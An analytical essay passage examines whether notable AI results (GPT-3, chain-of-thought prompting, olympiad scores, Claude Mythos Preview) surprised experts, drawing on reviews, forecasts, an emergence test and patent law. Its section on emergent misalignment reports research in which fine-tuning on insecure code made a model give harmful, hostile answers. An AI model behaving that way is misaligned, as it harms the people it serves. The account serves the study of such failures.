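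### The verdicts at NeurIPS

OpenAI submitted Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper to NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. Four anonymous reviewers read it, and the conference later published their reviews.

The first reviewer recommended the GPT-3 paper for the best paper award and wrote that a very large network's ability to perform a language task without any fine-tuning was "definitely novel and in my opinion unforeseen". The second reviewer called the few-shot approach "impressive, although not novel per se", because GPT-2 had already used it. The fourth thought the improvements were "not that surprising", since GPT-3 had more parameters, data and computation than the models it was compared with, and complained that the paper lacked scientific insights.

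These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers judged different things. The second reviewer judged the technique and was right that it was not new. The fourth judged the fact that a larger model scored higher, which almost everyone had expected. The first judged how much a model could do without fine-tuning.

The fourth reviewer also asked whether the improvement would continue in a straight line if the model were a thousand times larger, and whether better language modelling means that a model can reason with numbers. Asking these questions suggests that the reviewer had no theory that answered them. The reviewer had expected the direction of the change, but probably could not have predicted GPT-3's score on addition.

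The third reviewer concluded that either large transformers reach a "surprisingly high level of reasoning" merely by processing data, or they do not and researchers need better tests. This fits Horwich's account well, because GPT-3's scores cast doubt on the reviewer's background beliefs. But the reviewer could not tell whether to give up the belief that predicting text does not lead to reasoning or the belief that the tests measured reasoning. The reviewer did not say whether the result was new, but did suggest moving some of the experiments to an appendix because they were "fairly predictable" after the first few tables.

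The meta-review, a short explanation of the conference's decision, identified strong performance on diverse tasks as the novelty of Brown and colleagues' paper. It described the scientific insights as "limited" and the contribution as "largely engineering", but the experimental findings as strong enough for acceptance.

The paper then won one of the conference's three best paper awards. A committee of five researchers chose the winners (NeurIPS, 2020). Two members read each of the 30 submissions with the highest review scores, together with its reviews and the authors' replies, and the whole committee then read and ranked a shortlist of nine. The committee described the finding that a scaled-up language model can learn from a few examples as "a very surprising result" that was likely to stand the test of time. At least two members had presumably read the fourth reviewer's opinion that the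 improvements were not that surprising.

The committee's criteria included, as separate questions, whether a paper provides new insights and whether it is "creative and unexpected". Its explanation of the award to GPT-3 emphasises surprise and likely impact. This is compatible with the meta-review, since a result can be very surprising even if the paper doesn't explain it. But the committee and the meta-reviewer clearly gave different weight to the lack of an explanation.

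Nobody at NeurIPS reported a probability, and "very surprising" cannot be converted into one. *Making sense of surprise* describes an experiment in which people read about a runner called Erik with two laps left in a race. Some read that all the athletes were running together, and gave him a 14 per cent chance of winning on average. Others read that he was second behind a single leader, with everyone else far behind, and gave him 37 per cent. The second group still rated a win by Erik as more surprising, at 4.16 on a five-point scale against 3.96. The difference is small, but it suggests that people's stated surprise depends on what they compare the outcome with as well as on how likely they thought it was.

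### Gwern's reading of GPT-3

One of the fullest accounts of being surprised by GPT-3 comes from outside the conference, in Gwern's 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had surprised most people, including him. He had read the papers on scaling laws, but he thought the results of several other large models suggested that the curves had begun to bend, so that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its curve had not bent.

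Gwern had enough information, but his theory about where the gains from scale would run out was wrong. He also describes failing to see the consequences of an argument much like Chalmers's, that a model cannot predict text really well without something like general intelligence. He thought the argument was logically impeccable but never found it convincing, because nobody could say how much text or how large a network such a model would need. For all anyone knew, it might have needed more text than exists.

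His surprise made him more confident in an idea that others had been arguing for decades, that simple networks would become intelligent if they were made large enough. He had been highly sceptical of these people when he first became interested in AI, but in 2020 he wrote, "I was wrong and they were right." He took GPT-3 as a reason to think that general AI might need fewer new ideas than most researchers believed, and he called GPT-3's design obsolete.

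So Gwern and nostalgebraist agreed that GPT-3's method was old, but they differed over what to make of a larger model that followed the trend. nostalgebraist found little to learn from it, whereas Gwern learned something because he had expected the trend to break.

Gwern also noticed that standard language tests gave little sign of the jokes and stories GPT-3 could write. He wrote that the results on in-context learning might have led readers to expect them, but only readers who already thought this kind of learning was important. Baras and Na'aman's condition of significance would explain this. Someone who saw few-shot prompting as a curiosity could read the same tables without surprise because the results didn't matter much to them. Gwern complained that researchers had shown remarkably little interest when the paper came out.

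He asked in the essay whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that this would happen where it did, and answered, "Not that I know of." This is one well-read person's impression, and somebody may have made such a prediction privately. If he is right, even people who believed in scaling had predicted only that larger models would be more capable, not which abilities would appear at 175 billion parameters.

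### Remembering what one expected

All of these people described their expectations after they knew the outcome, which makes the descriptions less reliable. Fischhoff (1975) gave people a passage about a historical event or a clinical case, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups were each also told that a different one of the outcomes had occurred, so three of them were told something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been. People who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than the first group did, whether or not it was true. Fischhoff reports that they were largely unaware of this influence.

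The effect is known as hindsight bias, and attempts to repeat this particular experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. A 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff is closer to the case of GPT-3. People read about the designs of scientific experiments, and those who were also given the results found them less surprising than those who were asked to imagine the results. FORRT lists one replication of that study, which succeeded with 608 participants and found a moderate average effect of 0.40 standard deviations.

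If hindsight bias affected readers of the GPT-3 paper, it would have made the results seem more predictable than they had been. The fourth reviewer's "not that surprising" is therefore weaker evidence of what people expected than Gwern's admission that he had expected the curves to bend, because the bias works against such admissions and Gwern also said what he had believed and why. For the same reason, the researchers who told Quanta Magazine about their shock five years later deserve some credit, although people may exaggerate to tell a good story, and journalists look for dramatic memories.

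The bias also affects how people judge their theories. *Hindsight bias* argues that the test of a model of the world is how much probability it gave to what happened, and that people looking back think their model gave it much more than it did. The essay recommends writing predictions down in advance. A reader in 2020 who believed scaling would soon fail, and had never written this down, could easily have misremembered expecting GPT-3 and kept the theory. If they had written down a probability of 1/64, they would have had to explain 6 bits of surprise.

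## How often surprise and new methods have gone together

GPT-3 surprised researchers without using a new method, so the method criterion and the surprise criterion classify it differently. Cases like this make it necessary to choose between the criteria. The table sorts GPT-3 and several other developments by whether they used a new method and whether they surprised informed people when they appeared. For surprises from old methods, it also notes whether the cause was scale or a different use of the method.

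| | Surprised informed people | Surprised few people at the time |
|---|---|---|
| New method | BERT (2018); gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad (2025) | The transformer (2017) |
| No new method | Sentiment neuron, 2017 (scale); GPT-3's skills, 2020 (scale); chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 (different use); ChatGPT, 2022 (different use); emergent misalignment, 2025 (different use) | GPT-3's average loss, 2020 |

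The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, because the company has not said how it built the model. For most of the other cases, the evidence about method is good because it comes from published papers. The evidence about surprise is weaker because much of it comes from people's memories.

### The transformer and GPT-3 in researchers' memories

Several researchers told Quanta Magazine how they or their colleagues reacted to the transformer in the summer of 2017. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University heard Jakob Uszkoreit, one of its inventors, present it at a workshop in New York. He stressed how little of the design came from any knowledge of language, and she recalls that the audience dismissed it as a collection of hacks. Ray Mooney of the University of Texas found it fairly interesting but saw no immediate breakthrough. Thomas McCoy's research team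 considered looking into transformers but decided they were a passing fad. Christopher Potts of Stanford overlooked the paper, and thinks that even now a reader could hardly tell from it what transformers would lead to.

The exception was Nazneen Rajani, then Mooney's doctoral student. She remembers a lively discussion in his reading group, where the students thought the paper might be a turning point. She suspects Mooney was unimpressed because attention had been around for some time. Attention was indeed older, but Google's researchers were the first to build a whole language network around it and drop the step-by-step processing of recurrent networks. A team with only the earlier papers would not have had this design to follow, so the transformer belongs in the upper row.

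It is harder to say whether the transformer surprised people. None of the five recalls being astonished by the results in the paper. But the sceptics thought it unlikely that transformers would later take over the field, as Mooney admits. He still thinks the transformer is conceptually the wrong model of language, and says he did not realise that such a model could do amazing things with enough data. The table classifies the transformer by the reaction in 2017, but the surprise came later, when other people found out what it could do.

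BERT, which Google released in October 2018, was one of the first such findings. It was a transformer trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides of the gap, and this training procedure was new. Julian Michael, a doctoral student at the time, remembers that many projects were abandoned and that scores on the standard tests rose much faster than expected. The evidence for surprise is mainly a few recollections.

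By 2020 the method was familiar, and the reactions were stronger. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania got early access to GPT-3 and tried it on the topics of his recent doctoral students' dissertations. He felt he could reproduce in a month what had taken a student five years, and called the experience a "career-existential crisis". Yejin Choi found that GPT-2's commonsense knowledge had been close to worthless, while about two thirds of GPT-3's was good. Rajani was amazed that she could teach the model a new task in three or four lines of ordinary language.

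Of the stories in the interviews, Potts's comes closest to a failed prediction, because he had a definite expectation and a test for it, though the only record of either is his memory. He planned to give GPT-3 some logic questions, expecting that it would fail and that this would show his group it had only memorised text. It did not fail, and after several attempts he told them that it was much more than a "party trick". He is also the clearest example of someone who ignored a new method and was later shocked by what an old one could do.

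These interviews are limited as evidence because Quanta chose the people and edited their answers for a story about upheaval, which leaves little room for anyone who had expected it. Even so, the accounts differ. Sam Bowman already believed in scale, so GPT-3 probably surprised him less than the others. Anna Rogers denies that there was a paradigm shift, because since about 2013 researchers had been training on large amounts of text in the hope of doing better on other tasks.

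OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Callison-Burch says that he did not predict it and doubts that anyone did, though GPT-3 had prepared him for it. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalls that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared within a day. Yet OpenAI said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods as InstructGPT, a model it had described earlier that year, apart from slight differences in data collection. These methods fine-tune a model using people's ratings of its answers. The main change was that anyone could now talk to such a model through a simple web page, so part of the surprise was how much the public wanted to.

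### The sentiment neuron

Three years before GPT-3, OpenAI had a smaller surprise of the same kind. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network for a month on four graphics processors to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network carried 4,096 numbers, called units, forward from one character to the next. The researchers fed these units into a simple classifier that judged whether sentences from film reviews were favourable.

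The classifier got 91.8 per cent of a standard test right, compared with the previous best of 90.2 per cent from a combination of 30 models. With about a dozen labelled examples, it matched systems that other researchers had trained on almost 7,000.

The researchers found that one of the units the classifier relied on tracked the reviewer's mood almost by itself. On a separate set of film reviews, they got 92.3 per cent right using only a cut-off on this unit, against 92.9 per cent using all 4,096. When they fixed the unit at a positive value, the network wrote favourable reviews, and when they fixed it at a negative value, it wrote mostly unfavourable ones.

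OpenAI's announcement *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the researchers were "very surprised" that predicting characters had led the network to the concept of sentiment. This is better evidence than most because they wrote it at the time, although they already knew the result. They also said that they had "scaled up an existing model". Other researchers had published the network's design the year before, and the training objective was standard. The method was therefore clearly not new, and the surprise came mostly from scale, together with a careful choice of training text.

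Radford and colleagues might have expected some of this, because they had chosen product reviews to get good representations of sentiment, and knowing whether a reviewer is pleased helps to predict the next words. Earlier researchers had found units that tracked whether the text was inside a quotation, and Radford and colleagues described their own unit as a larger example of the same thing. They presumably thought the network was quite likely to represent sentiment somehow, but much less likely to do so in one unit.

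The single neuron for sentiment had attracted the most attention, but later work suggested that it mattered less than it first seemed. Researchers at the company Zuva found that removing it barely affected a classifier's performance and could even improve it, and that 100 randomly chosen units worked better than the neuron alone. Much of the information about sentiment must therefore also be elsewhere in the network. The network had still learned about sentiment from predicting text.

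### Chain-of-thought prompting

Surprises came from scale, but also from prompting a finished model differently. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of working between each question and its answer in ordinary few-shot prompts. In one example, a man has five tennis balls and buys two more cans of them. The usual prompt would give only the total, while theirs also showed how to reach it. The model then tended to write out its own working for the next question before answering.

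With eight such examples, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM model solved about 57 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, against about 18 per cent with ordinary examples. This beat the previous best system, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned for the task and paired with a second network that checked its answers. The examples may not be necessary, since *A Survey of Large Language Models (2023)* notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write out its reasoning. When Kojima and colleagues tried this instruction in 2022 with a descendant of GPT-3, its accuracy on one set of arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 79 per cent.

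These experiments changed no model parameters, so they involved no new method under the strict method criterion. Someone could still argue that this way of using a finished model was original enough to count as a new method, but *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) mentions earlier work by Nye and colleagues, who had language models write intermediate computations on a "scratchpad", mainly when working with programs. The placement in the lower row is therefore the most open to dispute in the table.

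The evidence that people were surprised is also indirect. Wei and colleagues called the gains striking, but nobody seems to have asked experts beforehand what they expected. The best evidence is the size of the gain, since researchers who expected it would presumably have tried the technique sooner. Scale mattered here too, since the technique did not help the smaller LaMDA models with such problems.

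Chain-of-thought prompting also shows that a model can have an ability for some time before anyone notices. PaLM could already solve these problems when users scored it at 18 per cent. Such a surprise corrects a measurement, so it can happen without any change to a model.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming tasks in which the answer contained a security flaw and did not mention it. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about one in five of the model's answers was harmful or hostile to people, a result nobody had been looking for. The original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the flawed code alone did not explain it.

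The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning was standard by then, and only the choice of training data was unusual. This case has the strongest evidence of surprise in the table, because the researchers polled experts before publishing. Turner and colleagues, who later reproduced the effect in much smaller models, wrote that the poll showed the result was highly unexpected.

The size of the effect is less certain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the measured rates depend on the judge, usually another language model, and on the score at which an answer counts as harmful. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's general ability, and it is sometimes hard to tell nonsensical answers from malicious ones. Two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in quite different ways. The result is still just as unexpected, but the "one answer in five" figure depends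 on which questions were asked and how the answers were marked.

Researchers soon looked for an explanation. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes work on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, in which nine very small additions to the parameters were enough to cause the misalignment. The researchers averaged the difference between the activations of the misaligned and normal models to get a single direction. Adding this direction to the normal model's activations made up to half of its answers harmful, and removing it from the misaligned model stopped the misbehaviour. Three of the six studies in the survey found that misalignment set in abruptly during fine-tuning. The survey also reports that larger models are more susceptible, so scale may have contributed to the surprise even though Betley and colleagues did not scale up a model.

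Emergent misalignment also shows that an unexpected finding need not be an advance in capability. GPT-4o learned the task it was given, but the training also changed it in unexpected ways.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and gave access only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes these skills to the model's strong coding and reasoning abilities. The company's *Claude Project Glasswing* adds that a model able to understand and change complex software can also find weaknesses in it. Anthropic's security testers wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model for these skills, and that they had resulted from general improvements.

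The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* went further than this, saying that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks. That does not follow from the testers' statement. Ordinary programming exercises include fixing bugs, some of which are security flaws, so a company could give a model a good deal of relevant practice without intending to teach it these skills. On either account, the builders got the skills as a by-product, as they did with GPT-3's translation.

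It is unclear whether Mythos Preview as a whole involved a new method. In the model's system card, a technical description, Anthropic reported that its index of general capability had been rising faster in the period before Mythos Preview than earlier. The recent slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the previous one, depending on where the company divided the period. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to advances by human researchers but did not publish the details, though it told some outside reviewers more. These advances may have been new methods or engineering that made a larger model practical.

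The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, leaned towards size as the explanation. He argued that the model should be above its predecessors' trend because it was larger, and that there is no break from the trend after allowing for this. He added that being able to make models larger again is in effect a break of its own. Outsiders can see neither the model's methods nor its scale, so his argument is a guess.

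There is some evidence that the cyber skills exceeded expectations. According to Futurism's *Myth or Legend?*, Logan Graham, who leads the company's security testers, told Bloomberg that they knew within hours that the model was different, but he did not say what they had expected. Outside estimates are more useful. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests of cyber ability. Based on the trend since early 2025, a model like this would have been expected about seven months later than it appeared (90 per cent interval: three to thirteen months), around November 2026.

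Most of those tests measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. Epoch AI thought the advance in finding flaws was much less clear, because earlier models were already good at it and companies had started to spend far more on looking for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described Mythos Preview as a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

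### Forecasts written down in advance

Written forecasts don't rely on memory, and they can be checked for errors in both directions. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several tests of AI. The table gives their central forecasts for the end of June 2022 on three of the tests, rounded to whole numbers, and the best results researchers had reported by then.

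| Test | Forecast | Outcome | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (problems from school mathematics competitions) | 13% | 50% | Extra training on mathematical text, written-out reasoning, and a vote among many answers |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57% | 68% | A smaller model trained on much more text |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to cause errors | 70% | 67% | Refinements of an established way of training |

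In 2021 the best score on MATH was about 7 per cent. Forecasters expected it to pass 50 per cent by 2025, which Steinhardt himself thought optimistic. Google's Minerva model reached that score in June 2022. Google made Minerva by training its PaLM model further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Minerva got about 34 per cent of the problems right when it answered each one once, and 50 per cent when the researchers had it answer each one many times and took the most common answer.

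Roughly 17 of the 37 points by which Minerva beat the forecast came from using the finished model differently. The rest came from PaLM's size, the additional text and the written-out reasoning, in proportions that cannot be worked out from the scores. Researchers published chain-of-thought prompting and the voting technique after the forecasters had answered, so the forecasters would have had to allow for techniques that nobody had yet described. This is one reason forecasts of a score can fail even when people understand the current methods well.

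The MMLU result came from Hoffmann and colleagues' work on the best ratio of data to parameters. Their model, with 70 billion parameters, beat one four times its size. It is debatable whether this counts as a new method, since they changed only the amounts of data and parameters. On a fourth test, recognising what happens in short video clips, progress was slightly faster than forecast.

On the altered images, forecasters expected four or five points of improvement in a year, but the gain was less than one. If the result had been as far above the forecast as it was below, someone might have written about an unexpected advance, while hardly anyone remembers being shocked that a score didn't rise.

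In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier contests) forecast risks to humanity and shorter-term developments. When the institute scored the shorter-term questions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI tests, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and the specialists about 25 per cent.

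The biggest miss concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters put the probability of an AI reaching gold-medal standard by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists put it at 8.6 per cent. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their models had reached that standard. The outcome had a surprisal of 5.4 bits for the superforecasters and 3.5 bits for the specialists.

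The methods had changed a good deal by then. Both companies used language models they had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and by 2022 nobody had published a system of this kind that worked nearly as well. The olympiad result is therefore in the upper row of the table, although the companies disclosed few details and a critic could call the training a combination of known parts. It has the clearest numerical evidence of surprise of all the cases here.

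The same participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen, which is made with renewable electricity. They expected it to be considerably cheaper by 2024 than it was. This makes it less likely that they were cautious about all technology, and suggests that their AI forecasts went wrong for reasons specific to AI, such as how fast companies increased their spending on it.

Estimates of cyber ability give a more recent check. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the AI Security Institute measures the length of the security tasks that models complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, or grew almost threefold in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially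 exceeded even the second estimate.

The institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. The Decoder notes that both models had reached the limit of the institute's tests, so the size of the miss is uncertain. The role of a new method is also unclear, since neither company has said enough about how it built its model.

Some older forecasts were instead far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov almost forty years later, in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions on special hardware, an approach that a researcher in 1958 would have recognised. Simon and Newell were roughly right about the method but underestimated how much computation it would need.

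### Which cases people remember

We can't use the table to estimate how often surprise and new methods go together, because its cases are not a random sample. Quanta asked about dramatic changes, and researchers write papers about results that stand out. A surprising result from an old method also makes a particularly good story. The table lists only two developments that surprised few people, but the real number must be very large, since most papers in the field report modest improvements that are soon forgotten.

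An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose 1,000 developments include 100 that use a new method. Thirty of these surprise informed people, as do 45 of the other 900. Then 60 per cent of the surprises involve no new method, which is close to what the table suggests. Yet developments that use a new method are six times as likely to surprise people as the others, at 30 per cent against 5. Readers cannot see this difference in a list of surprises alone, because it omits the other 925 developments.

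Forecasting contests are better in this respect, since the organisers fix the questions before anyone knows the answers. But they still choose tests that people find interesting, usually ones on which models do badly and have plenty of room to improve. The errors may also share a cause. If forecasters underestimated how much companies would spend on AI, that alone could explain most of the misses on MATH, MMLU and the olympiad, so the three wrong forecasts may be little more evidence than one.

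One well-documented case is enough to show that an old method can surprise informed people. Emergent misalignment is such a case, because experts gave their opinions before they could read the result. GPT-3 is nearly as good, because its recipe was published and people like Gwern stated exactly which of their expectations had been wrong. The evidence for the opposite case, a new method that surprised few people, is weaker because it rests on four people's memories of the transformer, and any of them may have forgotten how they felt in 2017.

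## Surprise as a test in artificial life and in patent law

Whether a result counts as surprising depends on who judges it and what they compare it with. Most people whom GPT-3 surprised never had to specify either. Researchers in artificial life, who build programs and robots that behave like living things, have tried to specify both so they could use surprise as a formal test. Patent offices have had to do something similar, because their examiners must decide whether an unexpected result makes an invention patentable.

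### The emergence test

Artificial life researchers in the 1990s often called a behaviour emergent because it had surprised them, and some then stopped looking for its cause. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, warned that this habit would bring the word into disrepute. They did not try to settle what emergence is. Instead they followed Turing, who had replaced the question of what intelligence is with a test that a human judge can carry out, and proposed three conditions for using the label:

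- Design: the designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language, L1.
- Observation: an observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the whole running system in a language, L2.
- Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions and the behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

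One of their cases is Langton's ant, a program in which an imaginary ant moves over a grid of black and white cells. When it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. When it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. Even someone who knows these rules is surprised to see that, over tens of thousands of moves, the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction.

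One robot follows walls as a result of two simpler behaviours, avoiding obstacles and seeking walls. The researcher Luc Steels called the wall-following emergent because the robot neither senses nor uses its distance from the walls on either side. Ronald and colleagues agreed that L1 and L2 differ here, but refused to call the behaviour emergent because they thought anyone who knew about the two simpler behaviours could easily work out the third.

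They considered surprise easy to produce, since even a beginner's conjuring trick can do it. They cared more about how "evanescent" the surprise is, meaning how easily the observer can dispel it by connecting L1 with L2.

A system can also stop counting as emergent once it no longer surprises people. In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated flocks of birds that steered by three rules: avoid crowding your neighbours, match their average heading, and move towards their average position. At the time, people regarded this as a clear case of emergence. Ronald and colleagues wrote that by 1999 one could argue the birds no longer passed, because the technique was so widely used in computer graphics that it had stopped being surprising. This example fits their own criterion rather badly, because surprise can fade through familiarity as well as explanation, and widespread use makes people familiar with a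 result without necessarily helping them explain it.

### GPT-3 under the emergence test

GPT-3 meets the design condition fairly easily. OpenAI's researchers specified how the network relates tokens to one another and how training adjusts the parameters, without reference to translation or arithmetic. They did not set the values of its 175 billion parameters by hand. However, Ronald and Sipper, in *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life*, later applied the test to neural networks that classify patterns and counted the networks' connection weights as part of L1.

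The observation condition excludes many of the people whom AI has surprised. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2022 without knowing how such models work may have been amazed, but that is not evidence of emergence. The NeurIPS reviewers and readers like Gwern qualify better, because they had studied how GPT-3 was made. None of them had seen its parameters, which OpenAI did not publish, but seeing them would probably have made little difference. Their L2 was the language of tasks, such as translating, adding or following examples.

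The surprise condition depends on how hard it is to understand why a training rule that lowers the average loss produces a model that removes stray symbols from a word after seeing one example. Radford and colleagues' remark about demonstrations of tasks on web pages explains part of this. The discovery of induction heads explains more, and Olsson and colleagues came close to a full account of in-context learning in very small models, but nobody has one for a model of GPT-3's size. GPT-3's in-context learning passed the test in 2020, and it still passes if surprise ends only with an explanation. If familiarity is enough to end it, as with the simulated birds, GPT-3 has probably lost the label, because users now expect chatbots to follow examples.

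The test can give a different answer from Wei and colleagues' definition of emergent abilities, because the test does not compare models of different sizes. GPT-3 set a record on quiz questions, but scores improved smoothly with model size, so the ability was not emergent by their definition. The ability can still pass this test, because an observer who knows the design can't explain how the network came to store and retrieve the answers.

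The test is easy to pass, however. Ronald and Sipper gave the label to networks that recognise handwritten characters, and GPT-2 would pass for the same reasons as GPT-3. They also concluded that if people can specify a task only vaguely, any solution will surprise them and will pass. So the test can show that people do not fully understand how GPT-3 works, but not that GPT-3 contained anything new.

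### Three grades of surprise

Ronald and Sipper also distinguished grades of surprise, by analogy with the writer Henry Bauer's distinction between the known, the known unknown and the unknown unknown. (Christiano also used the term "unknown unknown" in defining prosaic AGI.) They called the absence of surprise "unsurprise". An "unsurprising surprise" stays within well-defined bounds, so the observer expects something of the kind but not the details. A "surprising surprise" leaves the observer totally taken aback.

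Conventional engineers aim for unsurprise. In *Surprise versus unsurprise*, Ronald and Sipper (2001) give the example of a mail cart that follows lines painted on an office floor. The engineer who lays out the lines understands the geometry and can predict what the cart will do. In another example, an engineer uses simulated evolution to develop a robot that collects rubbish at night. The robot picks up 72 per cent of the items, which satisfies the client. The engineer intended to get a robot that worked, but cannot fully explain how it does so and is amazed whenever they think about it. Ronald and Sipper compare this to planning your own surprise birthday party.

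Their earlier paper describes how such a project can go wrong. A face scanner based on a neural network recognises 98.5 per cent of faces in the laboratory, but only 2.3 per cent on its first day at the entrance to a city hall. The engineer finds that the lighting there is different, which is an explanation in L2. But the engineer cannot explain the failure in terms of neurons and weights, and can only retrain the network on the spot.

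The grade of surprise depends on the person as well as the result. GPT-3's average loss was close to an unsurprise for anyone who trusted the scaling laws. Its in-context learning was an unsurprising surprise for OpenAI's researchers, who had trained the model to find out whether this ability would improve but had published no bounds on how much. It was probably nearer to a surprising surprise for Christopher Potts, who had expected GPT-3 to fail his logic questions and planned to use the failure as a lesson for his group.

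Most later models seem to belong in the middle grade for specialists, partly because GPT-3 changed what specialists expect. A company that trains a larger model now has reason to expect some new skills without knowing which. Claude Mythos Preview was skilled at attacking software, but earlier models already had this kind of skill to some extent. Epoch AI estimated that it was about seven months ahead of the trend, which is a limited surprise.

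The gold-medal scores at the mathematics olympiad are harder to grade. The superforecasters had thought them very unlikely, but the tournament's organisers had asked about this outcome three years earlier, so it was a known unknown. Nobody was looking for emergent misalignment when Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code made it hostile on other subjects. This finding is the best candidate for a surprising surprise since 2020, and it fits Ronald and Sipper's remark that such surprises in engineering are almost always nasty. The grade therefore depends both on whether people had thought of the possibility and on how likely they thought it was.

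Ronald and colleagues saw that a test based on surprise would be more reliable if observers wrote down their expectations. They cite Peter Cariani, who described emergence as a deviation from the observer's model of a system, and add that anyone who agrees with him would want to do this before diagnosing emergence. Few people had written down their expectations for GPT-3's skills.

### Unexpected results in American patent law

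Patent examiners have to decide whether an invention would have been obvious, before the application, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. This person is a hypothetical specialist whom the law presumes to know the relevant earlier work, called the prior art. Examiners in the United States follow a manual from the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO). Under its section *Supporting a Rejection Under 35 U.S.C. 103* (2024), they establish what the prior art contained, how the invention differs from it and how skilled an ordinary practitioner is, and they weigh any other evidence. If the invention then looks obvious, the applicant can reply that it had unexpected results.

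The reply has to meet a standard of evidence. The applicant can compare the invention with the closest prior art, according to *Burden on Applicant*, a commentary on the manual by the patent firm BlueIron. Another BlueIron page, *What is the burden on applicants when presenting evidence of unexpected results?* (2024), quotes the requirement that the differences be unexpected and "of both statistical and practical significance". In *In Re Richard Gelles, William P. Gergen and Robert G. Lutz* (1992), the applicants had increased a material's impact strength by 30 per cent. The court held that words such as "surprising" in their application were not evidence, and that they had offered nothing objective, such as an expert's sworn statement, to show that the increase was unexpected.

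By this standard, the NeurIPS committee's phrase "a very surprising result" would carry little weight without supporting facts. OpenAI's table of scores for eight model sizes would help an applicant much more.

Applicants who only change a known variable have an additional difficulty, which is the rule that finding the best values by routine experimentation is not inventive. The USPTO still cites the 1955 case *In re Aller* for this rule. The applicants in that case ran a known chemical process at 40 to 80 °C with 25 to 70 per cent acid, where the earlier process had used 100 °C and 10 per cent. They reported better results, with acetone yields of 71 to 88 per cent. According to the opinion text in vLex's *Application of Aller*, the court saw no difference in kind, because the improvements could just as well have come from routine variation in temperature or acid.

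The applicant can overcome this rule by showing that the new values produce an unexpected result. In 2018 an appeal court repeated that a changed process parameter may deserve a patent if the result is "different in kind and not merely in degree". In 2023 it described a difference of degree as "not as persuasive", which suggests that such a difference still counts as evidence, though weaker.

Courts have also considered whether a change in size can justify a patent. In *In re Rose*, a court refused a patent on packages of timber so large that they needed a lift truck, because smaller packages that people could lift by hand were already known. In *In re Rinehart*, a court remarked that "mere scaling up" of an old process would not justify a patent if the process was capable of being scaled up. For GPT-3, the main dispute is whether the earlier method met that condition.

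### GPT-3 as an imaginary patent application

Suppose OpenAI had applied for an American patent on a language model with 175 billion parameters that performs tasks from examples in its prompt. Ignoring the other legal requirements, an examiner would probably start with GPT-2 and the three larger models that other teams had built. Model size was a result-effective variable, the patent term for a variable already known from the prior art to affect the result. Kaplan and colleagues had measured how it affected the loss, and the GPT-2 paper had suggested that it also affected the ability to perform tasks.

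OpenAI could reply that the step was too large to count as routine. The manual's examples mostly concern overlapping or close values, such as titanium alloys with 0.75 and 0.8 per cent nickel. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the largest earlier model and a hundred times the size of GPT-2. An examiner who calls a change routine optimisation must also explain why a skilled person would have reasonably expected it to succeed. In 2020 skilled people such as Gwern and nostalgebraist disagreed about this.

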